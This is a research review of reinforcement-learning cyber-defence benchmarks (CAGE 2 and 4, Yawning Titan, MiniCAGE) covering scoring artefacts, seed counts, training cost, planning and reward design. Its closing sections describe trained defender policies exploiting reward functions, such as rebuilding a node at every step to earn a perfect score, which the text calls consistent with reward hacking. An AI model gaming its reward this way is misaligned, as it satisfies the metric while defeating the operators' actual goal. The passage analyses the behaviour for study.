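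The same problem affects attempts to measure the trainer's defects. Learning from all 25 episodes in each update raised seed 4101's final score from −316.72 to −254.45, with the same number of episodes used for learning. Seed 4102's score changed from −218.71 to −224.07, a difference too small to measure reliably. Keeping the single network layout lowered seed 4101's final score by 70.4 points, although the run with that layout had scored higher at all four earlier checkpoints.

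It is also unclear how typical the released policy is. Its files don't record how long it trained or whether King and colleagues chose it from several runs. The default training code builds a slightly smaller neural network than the released one. *Trident* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to design attackers, reports a score of −202.34 for a retrained KEEP. This is within the interval for repeated tests of the released policy, so a reader couldn't tell from the score alone that the policy is a different one.

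### Actions that the simulator discards

Some of the differences between CAGE 4 scores come from how the simulator handles busy agents. If an agent chooses a new action before its current one finishes, the simulator discards the new action but still deducts a point if it was a Restore. According to TTCP's documentation, agents should wait, but the simulator reports no error if they don't, and the contest's record shows only that the agent did nothing new.

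Suppose an agent starts a five-step rebuild of a server at step 10 and sends another Restore at each of steps 11, 12 and 13. The three later Restores are discarded and only the server is rebuilt, but the team loses four points. The maintainers describe the discarding as intended, but Rice and colleagues found no earlier report of the penalty for discarded actions.

An agent that uses the documented observation can't tell directly whether it is busy, although it could keep track of how long its own actions take. KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because both have code that reads the simulator's busy signal. Switching this check off in the released policies had a large effect against the standard attacker:

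| Defender | Score with check | Score without check | Loss from switching it off | Extra Restore charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 99.58 | 103.45 |
| H-MARL | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 | 145.98 |

H-MARL's loss consists entirely of these penalties, and KEEP's loss is indistinguishable from them. Against nine other attackers, switching off KEEP's check lowered its score by 81.79 to 155.05 points. Without the checks, the two defenders would be 4.49 points apart, so most of H-MARL's lead in this comparison depends on the code that handles busy agents.

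Restore penalties add substantially to a defender's loss even when every rebuild goes ahead. With its check on, KEEP sends about 77 Restores per episode, and their penalties make up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL sends about 37, and their penalties make up 27.3% of its loss. The difference in penalties accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders. Their ranking therefore depends heavily on the size of the Restore penalty, though this doesn't explain why KEEP rebuilds more often.

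Discarded actions can also distort the results of experiments in which a supervisor overrides a defender. Rice and colleagues wrote a simulated supervisor that was given the list of compromised hosts and ordered the responsible agent to rebuild them. Against the impact-focused attacker, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP agents and 35.8% of those to H-MARL agents took effect. When the supervisor waited until an agent was free, about 99% of its orders took effect, and the score improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL.

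H-MARL seemed harder to direct than KEEP in large part because its agents were busy more often, which has little to do with how well they respond to instructions. With immediate orders, the supervisor recovered 48.7% of the extra loss that the impact-focused attacker caused KEEP, but only 14.0% of H-MARL's. With orders that waited, it recovered 67.3% for KEEP and 58.7% for H-MARL.

Another version of the supervisor, with no limit on how often it could intervene, could incur large penalties. Paired with KEEP against the standard attacker, it scored −520.29 when it sent orders immediately and −192.84 when it waited. The simulator executed the same actions in both cases, so the difference of about 327 points came entirely from penalties for discarded Restores.

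### Training with and without the busy check

The busy check also changes what PPO learns from. While an agent is busy, KEEP's trainer records no step for it and adds any rewards from that time to the agent's next decision. The standard method for long actions would credit those rewards to the decision that started the action. Without the check, PPO trains on every step, and the agent receives the penalty for a discarded Restore immediately.

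Rice and colleagues trained KEEP both ways with four seeds. The two runs in each pair started with identical networks and saw the same sequence of layouts. The table gives the average scores, with the check switched on during testing for both groups so that discarded Restores don't distort the comparison:

| Updates | Trained with check | Trained without check | Advantage of training with check | Seeds where training with check led |
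|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 | −1,212.8 | 0 of 4 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 | 145.4 | 4 of 4 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 | 164.8 | 4 of 4 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 | 249.8 | 4 of 4 |

Training without the check is much faster at first but soon falls behind. The immediate penalties may teach the policy early on to use Restore less, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the changes in how PPO discounts and assigns rewards. The runs without the check stopped at 400 updates, so they might have caught up with more training.

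The reversal occurred with all four seeds, but that is a small sample. At 400 updates, the 95% interval for the average advantage runs from −0.4 to 500.0. A simple test that counts only which side won each pair gives a p-value of 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs. The experiment is good evidence that the check matters early in KEEP's training, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much.

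### What a published score should disclose

The audit covers one benchmark and two learned defenders, so its figures may not apply to other benchmarks or defenders. In CAGE 2, for example, actions finish in one step, so an agent can't be busy. Rice and colleagues did not test a defender built on CAGE 4's documented observation. Such a defender would have no busy check unless its designers added one. Their supervisor was a script, so the results don't show how a human supervisor would perform.

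The problems they found are nevertheless easy to miss from a score alone. They propose five disclosures for anyone who publishes a CAGE 4 result:

| Disclosure | What to state | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | The exact policy and code version, and whether the policy is the released one or a retrained one | The retrained KEEP in *Trident* scores within the released policy's interval |
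| Sampling and spread | How the policy picks actions, all the seeds, the number of episodes and what any "±" measures | *Trident* gives ±1.42 across three tests of 500 episodes, while KEEP's single episodes vary by 49 to 83 points |
| Criterion and scenario | What the experimenters scored, by what rule and on which network | 45.6% of KEEP's Restores hit a compromised host, but 71.6% hit a host with an earlier alert |
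| Attacker | Which attacker the defender faced | The impact-focused attacker raises both defenders' losses about sixfold |
| Counting | Whether action counts include discarded actions, and how many Restores the defender sent and completed | Without its check, KEEP sends about 103 Restores per episode that never run |

Rice and colleagues checked five published sets of CAGE 4 results against the first four requirements, and none met all four. One set listed a team of seven defenders alongside teams of five. For newly trained defenders, Rice and colleagues also recommend seeding every process, using fresh network layouts and stating how the trainer treats busy agents.

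### How many episodes and training runs a claim needs

Suppose a new defender seems to beat KEEP by 20 points. The claim could be that this trained policy is better than KEEP's released policy, which requires enough test episodes. It could also be that the new training method is better, which requires enough training runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of runs from the error rates a researcher is willing to accept. A standard approximation for comparing two averages is

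$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of episodes or training runs on each side, s is their standard deviation and d is the true difference. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Using 63 points for KEEP's episodes and 66.5 points for its training runs gives:

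| True difference | Episodes for each policy | Training runs for each method |
|---|---|---|
| 4.65 points | About 2,900 | About 3,200 |
| 10 points | About 620 | About 690 |
| 20 points | About 160 | About 170 |
| 50 points | 25 | 28 |

The two columns are similar only because the two standard deviations happen to be close. An extra episode takes little processor time, whereas each KEEP training run takes days. Using the same networks for both policies would reduce the episode count by only about a tenth, because most of the variation comes from the sampled actions.

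More test episodes can't make up for too few training runs. With three runs and 100 episodes per run, a method's average score has a standard error of about 38.5 points. With unlimited episodes, the standard error would still be about 38.4.

The training column is also very uncertain because it relies on only three KEEP runs. If final scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation is about 35 to 418 points. Detecting a 50-point difference could therefore take as few as 8 runs per method or as many as 1,100. A sensible approach is to train a small batch of runs first, estimate the spread, and then decide how many more are needed.

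General recommendations vary for the same reason. McFadden and colleagues suggest at least 5 training runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. *Position* (2024) recommends at least 100 seeds for each algorithm on each task, after finding that a common way of calculating 95% intervals often fails with fewer. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used 25 training runs for each setting and tested every final policy for 1,000 episodes, far more than most work in the field.

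An interval shows how uncertain an average score is. Agarwal, Schwarzer and Castro (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that conclusions based only on average scores in an Atari benchmark often changed under a fuller statistical analysis. Scores on security tasks can vary just as much. When McFadden and colleagues trained an agent 20 times to find web vulnerabilities, it found 75.2% of them on average, with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 90.9%. A version with a more precise observation averaged 85.3%, with an interval from 76.7% to 94.0%. The second version looks better and more consistent, but the size of the improvement is still uncertain even with 20 runs.

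## What training costs in simulated steps and computing time

Repeating a training run with many seeds is practical only if each run takes little computing time. PPO defenders often need millions of environment steps per run, which can take anywhere from seconds to years, depending on how fast the simulated or real network runs them.

### Why PPO needs so much experience

PPO trains on each batch of simulated steps for several passes and then discards it. With the Stable-Baselines3 defaults, a run of 2.5 million steps involves about 1,220 rounds of data collection and 390,000 gradient updates, and each step is used in ten of those updates.

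A DQN replays old experience, but it doesn't necessarily use each step more often than PPO does. With the settings Bates and colleagues chose, it draws 32 stored steps after every four new ones, so it uses each step about eight times. However, it can reuse a step over the next 200,000 steps, or about 98 PPO rounds.

This difference matters most for rare events. Suppose an intruder reaches the operational server in one CAGE 2 episode out of 50. A PPO round covers about 20 episodes, so about two-thirds of rounds contain no such attack. When one does occur, PPO makes ten training passes over the data and then discards it. These attacks also become rarer as the defender improves.

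Noisy returns increase the number of samples that training needs. Suppose that rebuilding a server early saves one point on average, but chance gives the return a standard deviation of 10 points. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,570 examples of each choice, by the formula used earlier to choose the number of test episodes. If the critic's predictions cut the standard deviation to 3 points, about 140 examples of each would be enough.

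### Steps, updates, hours and whole studies

Environment steps measure how much experience a defender needs, but papers do not always count them in the same way. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator with one attacker and three defenders. All four agents act in each environment step, so a paper that reports agent-steps as environment steps overstates such a simulator's speed fourfold.

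The number of gradient updates depends on PPO's settings. Over 2.5 million steps, PPO makes about 390,000 updates with the settings from the 2017 robot tests and about 29,000 with those from the Atari tests.

Wall-clock time also depends on the simulator and hardware, and published figures can differ. Hammar and colleagues report that Cardiff's winning CAGE 2 defender took 2,000 minutes to train. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (2025) reports 300 minutes for the same defender, and both sources give it the same score against B-line.

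| Training run | Network | Environment steps | Time or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues, Yawning Titan | 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 million | Intel i9, Apple M1 and M3 Pro processors; Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards |
| Bates and colleagues, CAGE 2 | 13 hosts | 2.5 million | Same hardware |
| Symes Thompson and colleagues, Yawning Titan | 10, 20 or 40 nodes | 10 million | – |
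| KEEP, retrained by Rice and colleagues, CAGE 4 | Varies by episode | 5 million | Days |
| Jankowski, short demonstration | 15 to 30 hosts | 246,000 | About a minute on a laptop-class processor |
| Cardiff's defender, CAGE 2 | 13 hosts | – | 300 or 2,000 minutes |

The KEEP figure is based on 2,000 updates, each using five episodes of 500 steps. The original trainer simulates five times as many episodes as it uses, so the same training would take 25 million simulated steps with it.

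A whole study takes far more steps and computing time than one run. Bates and colleagues trained PPO in Yawning Titan on 150 combinations of network size, reward, turn order and action list. They did 25 runs for each, a total of 3,750 runs and about 5.6 billion steps. All their experiments together, including preliminary work and re-runs, took about 1,478 processor days, or four years on a single processor.

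That total doesn't include a search for better settings, because the default ones worked well enough. Tuning can easily account for most of the steps. Tholl and colleagues tried 162 PPO configurations in much shorter runs. Training that many configurations once each for 2.5 million steps would take 405 million steps, and using 25 seeds per configuration would take about 10 billion.

### Training on a real network

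A simulator can compress hours of network activity into a fraction of a second. A real network can't, and neither can an emulated one, because its virtual machines run real software. If each step takes 30 seconds, one run of 2.5 million steps takes

$$2{,}500{,}000 \times 30\ \text{s} = 75{,}000{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 868\ \text{days}$$

Twenty-five such runs, one after another, would take about 59 years, assuming each step takes 30 seconds. This assumption is realistic. *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* uses 30-second steps on a testbed of eight virtual servers, to leave time for attacks to run and for the program to read the logs.

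Running 100 copies of the network at once would shorten a run to under nine days but would need 100 times the equipment. By comparison, Jankowski's full simulator completes about 144 steps per second on a laptop-class processor, so it would finish 2.5 million steps in under five hours.

### Faster simulators and what they leave out

MiniCAGE, the lightweight version of CAGE 2 by Emerson and colleagues, gains most of its speed by simulating many networks at once. CybORG keeps a detailed record of files and processes, partly so that it could later control an emulated network. MiniCAGE replaces this record with arrays of numbers. In four speed tests with random actions, it ran about 15 to 950 times as fast as CybORG, with the largest gain in a test of 100 parallel iterations on a single processor.

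Emerson and colleagues ran the same scripted agents in both simulators to check that the two behave alike. One defender responds to attacks by rebuilding hosts, one uses decoys, and one does nothing. Each faced the attackers B-line and Meander for 500 episodes of 100 steps. The average scores of the six defender-attacker pairs had a correlation of 1.00 between the simulators and agreed within their standard errors.

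The agreement in average scores is good evidence that the main dynamics match. The correlation adds little, since six pairs with very different scores can correlate almost perfectly even if the simulators differ in detail. Three fixed scripts are unlikely to try every combination that a learning policy might find, although Emerson and colleagues argue that their agents together explore all the states and actions. A stricter test would train policies in MiniCAGE and check whether they score and act the same way in CybORG, after allowing for the bugs that MiniCAGE corrects.

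MiniCAGE also changes the task. By default, it offers one decoy action per host and automatically deploys the strongest decoy available. If the other actions stayed the same, this would reduce the number of actions from 145 to 54 and make exploration easier. But Bates and colleagues say the version they used had all 145. Step counts from the two versions would not be directly comparable.

Jankowski's simulator has a more drastic shortcut, a fast core that reaches 250,000 environment steps per second with 4,096 copies. The full engine reaches 144 on the same processor. In the full engine, defenders must interpret encoded Windows event logs mixed with harmless activity. The fast core replaces the logs with a single alert value for each host, calculated from the host's true condition. Policies do not transfer between the two, so Jankowski recommends the fast core only for tasks such as debugging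 the training code and estimating budgets.

A faster simulator doesn't speed up the rest of training. If the simulator originally takes a share p of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If the simulator takes up 90% of training time, making it 950 times as fast makes training only about 10 times as fast, because updating the neural networks takes as long as before. Jankowski's demonstration took about a minute to run 246,000 steps, though the fast core could produce that many in about a second at top speed. *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training attackers in penetration tests, speeds up the whole process by using a graphics card. PPO trained on it at 4 million steps per second, 80 times as fast as on the original simulator, NASim. The gain is smaller in short runs because the program has to compile first.

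Running more copies in parallel also means either fewer PPO rounds or fewer steps from each copy per round. With 100 copies and the default 2,048 steps from each, a round contains 204,800 steps, so a run of 2.5 million steps has only 12 rounds. Keeping each round at 2,048 steps in total would mean taking about 20 from each copy, and many of those steps would be close to a cut-off, where the critic's prediction replaces the recorded rewards.

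### Learning from fewer steps

Replay is the simplest way to get more from old experience. DQN needs a large memory of past steps, and the one that lost to PPO in the comparison by Tholl and colleagues had a very small memory. Bates and colleagues gave their DQN room for 200,000 steps and trained both algorithms for 2.5 million steps in MiniCAGE. With the standard reward, PPO averaged 1.41 compromised machines per step and DQN 1.57. In Yawning Titan, DQN did better than PPO with all five rewards, so neither algorithm is consistently better. When the reward there deducted one point for each compromised node, DQN averaged 3.80 compromised nodes and PPO 6.29.

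Learning from existing records would avoid new simulated steps, but the records have to show the effects of different responses. Hammar and colleagues proved that a CAGE 2 defender cannot work out what its actions do from passive observation. Two networks could produce identical observations and still respond differently to the same action. The defender therefore needs either a model of the network or controlled experiments.

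In the 2025 testbed study, researchers ran attacks and defensive actions for 24,386 steps, about eight and a half days at 30 seconds per step, and measured how many alerts followed. They fitted a model to these measurements and computed policies on it instead of on the testbed. The experiments took about a hundredth of the 2.5 million real steps in the earlier calculation, but the task was much simpler than CAGE 2, since the only decision was which of eight servers to recover. Someone also has to specify the form of the model, and any error in it carries over to the policy.

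Curricula and transfer still use PPO but give it an easier start. On the simulated ship's controls, PPO with a mask did better in under a million steps than plain PPO did in 2.5 million, and adding a curriculum helped further. A curriculum needs easier versions of the task that teach useful habits, while transfer needs a policy that fits the new network. Entity-based policies, for example, defended networks of other sizes without further training. Training an existing policy further is less dependable, as the mixed results for KEEP showed.

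Language models can supply knowledge that PPO would otherwise have to discover. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (Tholl, 2025) compares several ways to pass a language model's recommendations to PPO in CAGE 2. The recommendation can restrict the available actions, change the reward, become an extra input or add a term to the loss. All of these methods require a language model with sound security knowledge and a way to describe the network to it in text. The thesis lists the language model's own computing needs as a limitation.

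A language model can also replace PPO. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025), PPO trained for 10 to 20 minutes on each of two simulated incidents, one of them from CAGE 2. The language model needed no incident-specific training and achieved similar recovery times and failure rates, though without planning its average recovery time rose from 13 to 21. Avoiding the extra training matters little when a team can simulate the incident in advance, but is more useful when an unfamiliar incident is already under way.

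### Planning during the attack

Planning moves most of the computation from training to the moment of decision. The tree search by Hammar and colleagues repeats three stages at every step:

1. It keeps 1,000 guesses about the hidden state of the network, such as which hosts the attacker controls. After each observation, it moves the guesses forward in a simulator and favours those that best explain what the defender observed.
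2. It uses a causal graph, a map of which variables affect which others, to rule out pointless actions. Examples are starting a decoy that is already running and cleaning a host that the guesses consider clean. This shrinks the search tree by around 90–95%.
3. It simulates many possible futures, concentrating on actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average result.

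The table gives scores over 100 steps. In the last column, the attacker is B-line or Meander with equal probability.

| Method | Training | Time per decision | B-line | Meander | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff's PPO defender | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 seconds | −13.69 | −17.16 | −15.28 |
| Causal tree search | None | 0.1 seconds | −21.28 | −17.38 | −19.33 |
| Causal tree search | None | 1 second | −17.42 | −16.34 | −16.88 |
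| Causal tree search | None | 5 seconds | −13.23 | −16.46 | −14.85 |
| Causal tree search | None | 15 seconds | −12.98 | −15.87 | −14.43 |
| Tree search without the causal graph | None | 15 seconds | −30.88 | −45.19 | −38.04 |

With five seconds or more per decision, the causal search roughly matches Cardiff's defender. Its small lead is not reliable because the results come from only three seeds and not all the differences are statistically significant. The much larger gap between the two tree searches is strong evidence that the causal graph accounts for most of the efficiency.

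Hammar and colleagues describe their method as two orders of magnitude more efficient in computing time than Cardiff's. This holds for a few episodes but not for many. At 15 seconds per decision, a 100-step episode takes 25 minutes, so after 80 episodes the search has taken as long as Cardiff's 2,000 minutes of training. If training takes only 300 minutes, the search matches it after 12 episodes. In a real network with 30-second steps, however, a 15-second search would still be fast enough.

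The search adapts better than Cardiff's trained defender when the network changes. When the layouts of the user and enterprise zones were randomised in every episode, the search scored −13.32 against the B-line attacker, given 30 seconds per decision, while Cardiff's defender scored −429.

PPO needs a simulator only during training, and only has to reset it and step it forward, whereas the search needs one whenever it runs and must be able to start it from any guessed state. The search also needs the causal graph and the probability of each observation in each state. Hammar and colleagues proved that the search finds the best strategy given unlimited time, unlimited guesses and exact pruning. Exact pruning is too hard to compute in practice, so the tested version uses an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

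*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* reduces the time per decision by doing some of the computation in advance. The method groups the more than 10⁴⁷ states of CAGE 2 into 427,500 categories based on the attacker's position, its target and the decoys. It then takes 8.5 minutes to compute a basic policy, which it improves by looking ahead at each decision. With one step of lookahead, it averaged −13.32 against B-line and took 0.01 seconds per decision. The method needs well-chosen categories and a model of the network.

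The same study's ordinary PPO defender trained for 1,000 minutes and scored −280, far behind even the worst single-policy PPO entry to the contest, so it is a weak baseline. The testbed comparison is more balanced. PPO took 80 minutes to train and had an average cost of 19.71, while the planner took 17 minutes to prepare and had an average cost of 20.12 with its longest lookahead. When new background software changed the pattern of alerts, the planner adapted in 19 seconds once it had an updated model, while PPO needed more than 30 minutes of retraining.

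Researchers can also combine planning with PPO. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) uses a formal model of CAGE 2 to train a PPO variant called BF-PPO, which outperformed Cardiff's defender. BF-PPO still needs training and, unlike ordinary PPO, also needs the formal model.

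## How policies exploit the reward function

A reward function for network defence combines different harms into a single score, weighting each against the others. If the weights are wrong, a policy can raise its score by accepting a serious harm to avoid a minor one.

### Exchange rates in CAGE 2

In CAGE 2, the defender loses 1 point for using Restore and 0.1 points for each step in which the attacker has root access on a user machine. If the defender ignores spread and reinfection, rebuilding a user machine with n steps left changes its score by

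$$0.1n - 1$$

Rebuilding a host incurs a 1-point penalty. Where an attacker's root access is penalised at 0.1 points per step, a rebuild leaves the undiscounted return unchanged with ten steps left and lowers it with fewer. With γ at 0.99, ten steps of penalties total only 0.96 points, so the rebuild slightly lowers the discounted return even with ten steps left. On an enterprise server, where root access is penalised at 1 point per step, avoiding a single step of penalties offsets the rebuild.

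The formula favours doing nothing about user machines late in an episode. But CAGE 2's observation contains no clock, so a policy that uses only the current observation can't distinguish step 5 from step 95. Kiely and colleagues found that decoys made up a larger share of the top-ranked defender's actions in short episodes, and they suggested that the best strategy may change towards the end. This is weak evidence that the defender becomes passive late in an episode, because decoys will make up a larger share of actions in any short episode if the defender sets them up first.

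Reinfection can produce the opposite habit. Suppose the attacker needs three steps to regain root access on a rebuilt machine. Rebuilding a user machine then prevents 0.3 points of losses but incurs a 1-point penalty, while rebuilding an enterprise server prevents 3 points of losses for the same penalty. A short-sighted defender would give up the user machines and rebuild the same servers repeatedly, even though the attacker keeps reaching the servers through the user machines. An accurate critic would account for these later losses, so these reward weights do most harm when the critic is poor.

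Bates and colleagues' 2026 study lists further compromises that the reward function penalises equally. Root access on the operational server carries the same penalty as root access on an enterprise server, even though the attacker is then one action away from a disruption with a 10-point penalty. Compromise of an ordinary operational host carries the same penalty as compromise of a user machine, even though the host is much closer to the operational server.

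The designers closed one loophole in advance by making the attacker's first foothold permanent. Otherwise, the defender could remove it and end many intrusions at the start for a penalty of 1 point. According to Foley and colleagues, the foothold is permanent to prevent such trivial defences.

### Changing the size of the penalties

Three studies from the Alan Turing Institute tested how the reward affects what defenders learn. In the first, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, retrained Cardiff's winning CAGE 2 defender with altered penalties. They trained each version 15 times against each attacker, for 75,000 episodes per run, and scored every result with the original penalties. The table shows average scores over 100 steps:

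| Reward during training | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Original penalties of 0.1, 1 and 10 | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| Penalties of 0.1, 10 and 100 | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| Original penalties, with 0.1 points for each step without a penalty | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| Original penalties, with 1 point for each step without a penalty | −15.85 | −17.21 |

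On the published values, the fourth version deducts 10 points for each Restore and still deducts 0.1 points per step for a lost user machine, so a rebuild would need 100 steps, the whole episode, to make up for its penalty. The scores against Meander are consistent with a defender that gave up the user machines. A comparison of the 50-step and 100-step tests shows that this version lost about 0.52 points per step in the second half, compared with 0.16 for the original. The difference of 0.36 is close to the 0.4 points per step that the defender would lose if the attacker controlled the other four user machines.

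However, dividing every penalty by ten did almost as much damage, even though it leaves the exchange rates and the best possible policy unchanged, so that failure must come from the learning process. The study does not report which hosts the attacker held, so the fourth version may have failed for the same reason. The study is therefore evidence that PPO is sensitive to the reward's scale, but not that any policy exploited the reward.

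In the last two versions, the defender earned points when nothing bad happened, but Bates and colleagues found that it did not hack this reward by avoiding looking for intruders. CybORG's penalties depend on what the attacker controls, so a defender gains nothing by failing to detect it. The same bonus would be much riskier if the reward depended on alerts.

### Sparse rewards and the order of turns

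The standard CAGE 2 reward is dense, scoring many states and actions at every step. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) tested whether a sparse reward, given only in a few chosen states, would produce better defenders. The experiments used Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 nodes arranged in a line and an attacker that attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds. The sparse positive reward gives 1 point if no node is compromised at the end of a step. The sparse negative reward deducts 1 point if every node is compromised, and the dense reward deducts 1 point for each compromised node.

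In each step, simulators usually let the attacker act first and the defender second, and then calculate the reward. If the attacker takes a node and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The study therefore counted compromised nodes after every action.

With the attacker acting first, PPO trained on the sparse positive reward reached the best possible average, 0.9 compromised nodes per step, at every network size. In a 50-node network without decoys, the dense reward led to 7.68 and the sparse negative reward to 19.72. The results were less one-sided when the defender acted first:

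| Nodes | Sparse positive, no decoys | Dense, no decoys | Sparse positive, with decoys | Dense, with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 | 1.36 | 8.42 |

Without decoys, a defender that acts first can't stop an attack that follows in the same step. The network can end a step clean only when the attacker does nothing, so even a perfect defender receives the sparse reward in only 10% of steps. In the larger networks, this was too infrequent for the defender to learn from, and the dense reward worked better. Decoys can block attacks in advance, which makes the sparse reward frequent.

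### The 2026 comparison

The third study, which Bates and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extended the comparison to five rewards and to MiniCAGE, with 25 training runs for each setting.

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE, against B-line |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is in the user subnet |
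| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | As above, plus charges of 0.5 for restoring a node and 0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

To compare policies trained on different rewards, they used a ground-truth score. For step t, it is the larger of two counts of compromised nodes, one taken partway through the step and the other at the end:

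$$\text{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

If the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step and the defender clears one of them, the score is 3, while an ordinary reward would count 2. Lower scores are better. Calculating the score requires the simulator's hidden records, so it can be used in testing but not by a defender on a real network.

The worst-case measure is the average ground-truth score in the worst 5% of test results. For training, DT measures how much the reward curve fluctuates within a run, and DR′ measures how much the final reward differs between runs.

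Both training measures need careful interpretation. On a 50-node network, an agent can lose up to 5,000 points per episode under the dense reward but earn at most 100 under the sparse positive one, so the dense curves will fluctuate more unless they are rescaled first. DR′ subtracts an average from each run's reward and divides the result by a standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation both come from the same 25 runs, the division removes most of the spread that DR′ is supposed to measure.

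In Yawning Titan with decoys, the two rewards that give a point for a clean network did clearly best. The table gives average ground-truth scores across all network sizes:

| Reward | All turn orders | Worst 5% | Attacker first | Defender first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
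| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

The complex dense row contains an error. The results for its three turn orders average 7.63, not 6.21, and the paper's breakdown by network size lists 8.73 compromised nodes in a network that has only five. An overall average of 6.21 implies about 1.65 for that network. This reward does much worse than the best two, whichever average is correct.

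When the attacker and defender act in random order, the attacker sometimes acts twice before the defender can respond, and every reward led to worse results. With 50 nodes, the sparse positive policies lost an average of 27 nodes and the dense ones 32, although the best sparse run lost fewer than one. The sparse positive reward had worked in all 25 runs when the attacker went first, but it was very unreliable in the random order.

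### A perfect reward for constant rebuilding

The policies closely fitted the turn order, as their action counts show. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive policies restored a node in all 100 steps of an episode. They earned the maximum reward of 100 points even though the attacker broke in during about 90 of those steps. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys in about 99 steps and hardly ever restored a node.

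When the attacker acts first, constant rebuilding gives the best possible ground-truth score, so the policies were not allowing avoidable compromises that went uncounted within the step. The flaw is that neither the reward nor the ground-truth score penalises restoring a machine. On a real network, a machine rebuilt at every step would be unusable. If the purpose includes keeping the network usable, this behaviour is consistent with reward hacking, although the simple task's only stated goal was to keep the number of compromised nodes low.

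Penalising each restore didn't stop policies from overusing the action. When the attacker moved first, policies trained with the complex dense reward still restored a node in 81 of 100 steps, despite losing 0.5 points each time. Limiting the number of restores would address the overuse more directly than a penalty.

The change from restoring to using decoys appeared across 25 runs with the same reward, which is strong evidence that turn order determines what PPO learns. But Bates and colleagues tested each policy only with the turn order it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy trained with one order would behave under the other.

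### Does the result hold in MiniCAGE?

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more effective, lower-risk defenders. In MiniCAGE, their results support only part of this:

| Measurement | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| 95% interval | 1.24 to 1.34 | 1.23 to 1.48 | 2.66 to 2.87 | 1.31 to 1.51 |
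| Worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
| Difference between runs (DR′) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Server disruptions per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained root on user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Times it gained root on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Times it gained root on the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
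| Restores on user machines | 62.93 | 62.86 | 6.67 | 16.31 |
| Restores on enterprise hosts | 3.01 | 5.18 | 4.76 | 57.36 |
| Average CAGE 2 score per step | −1.37 | −1.01 | −2.25 | −0.99 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but its lead over the standard reward is small and their intervals overlap slightly. Its worst 5% is much worse, at 3.11 compromised hosts against 2.02 for the standard reward, and the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often. With DQN in place of PPO, the sparse positive reward again had a better average than the standard reward (1.48 against 1.57) but did worse in the worst 5% (2.97 against 2.32).

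The two rewards led to different defence strategies. The sparse positive policies mostly rebuilt user machines and kept the attacker on them. The standard policies rebuilt enterprise hosts and let the attacker reach the operational server about eight times per episode, but almost always stopped it before it caused a disruption. Bates and colleagues prefer the first strategy because user machines have the fewest privileges and matter least to operations. They think more tuning might reduce the disruptions. An organisation that mainly needs the operational server to keep running could reasonably prefer the second strategy.

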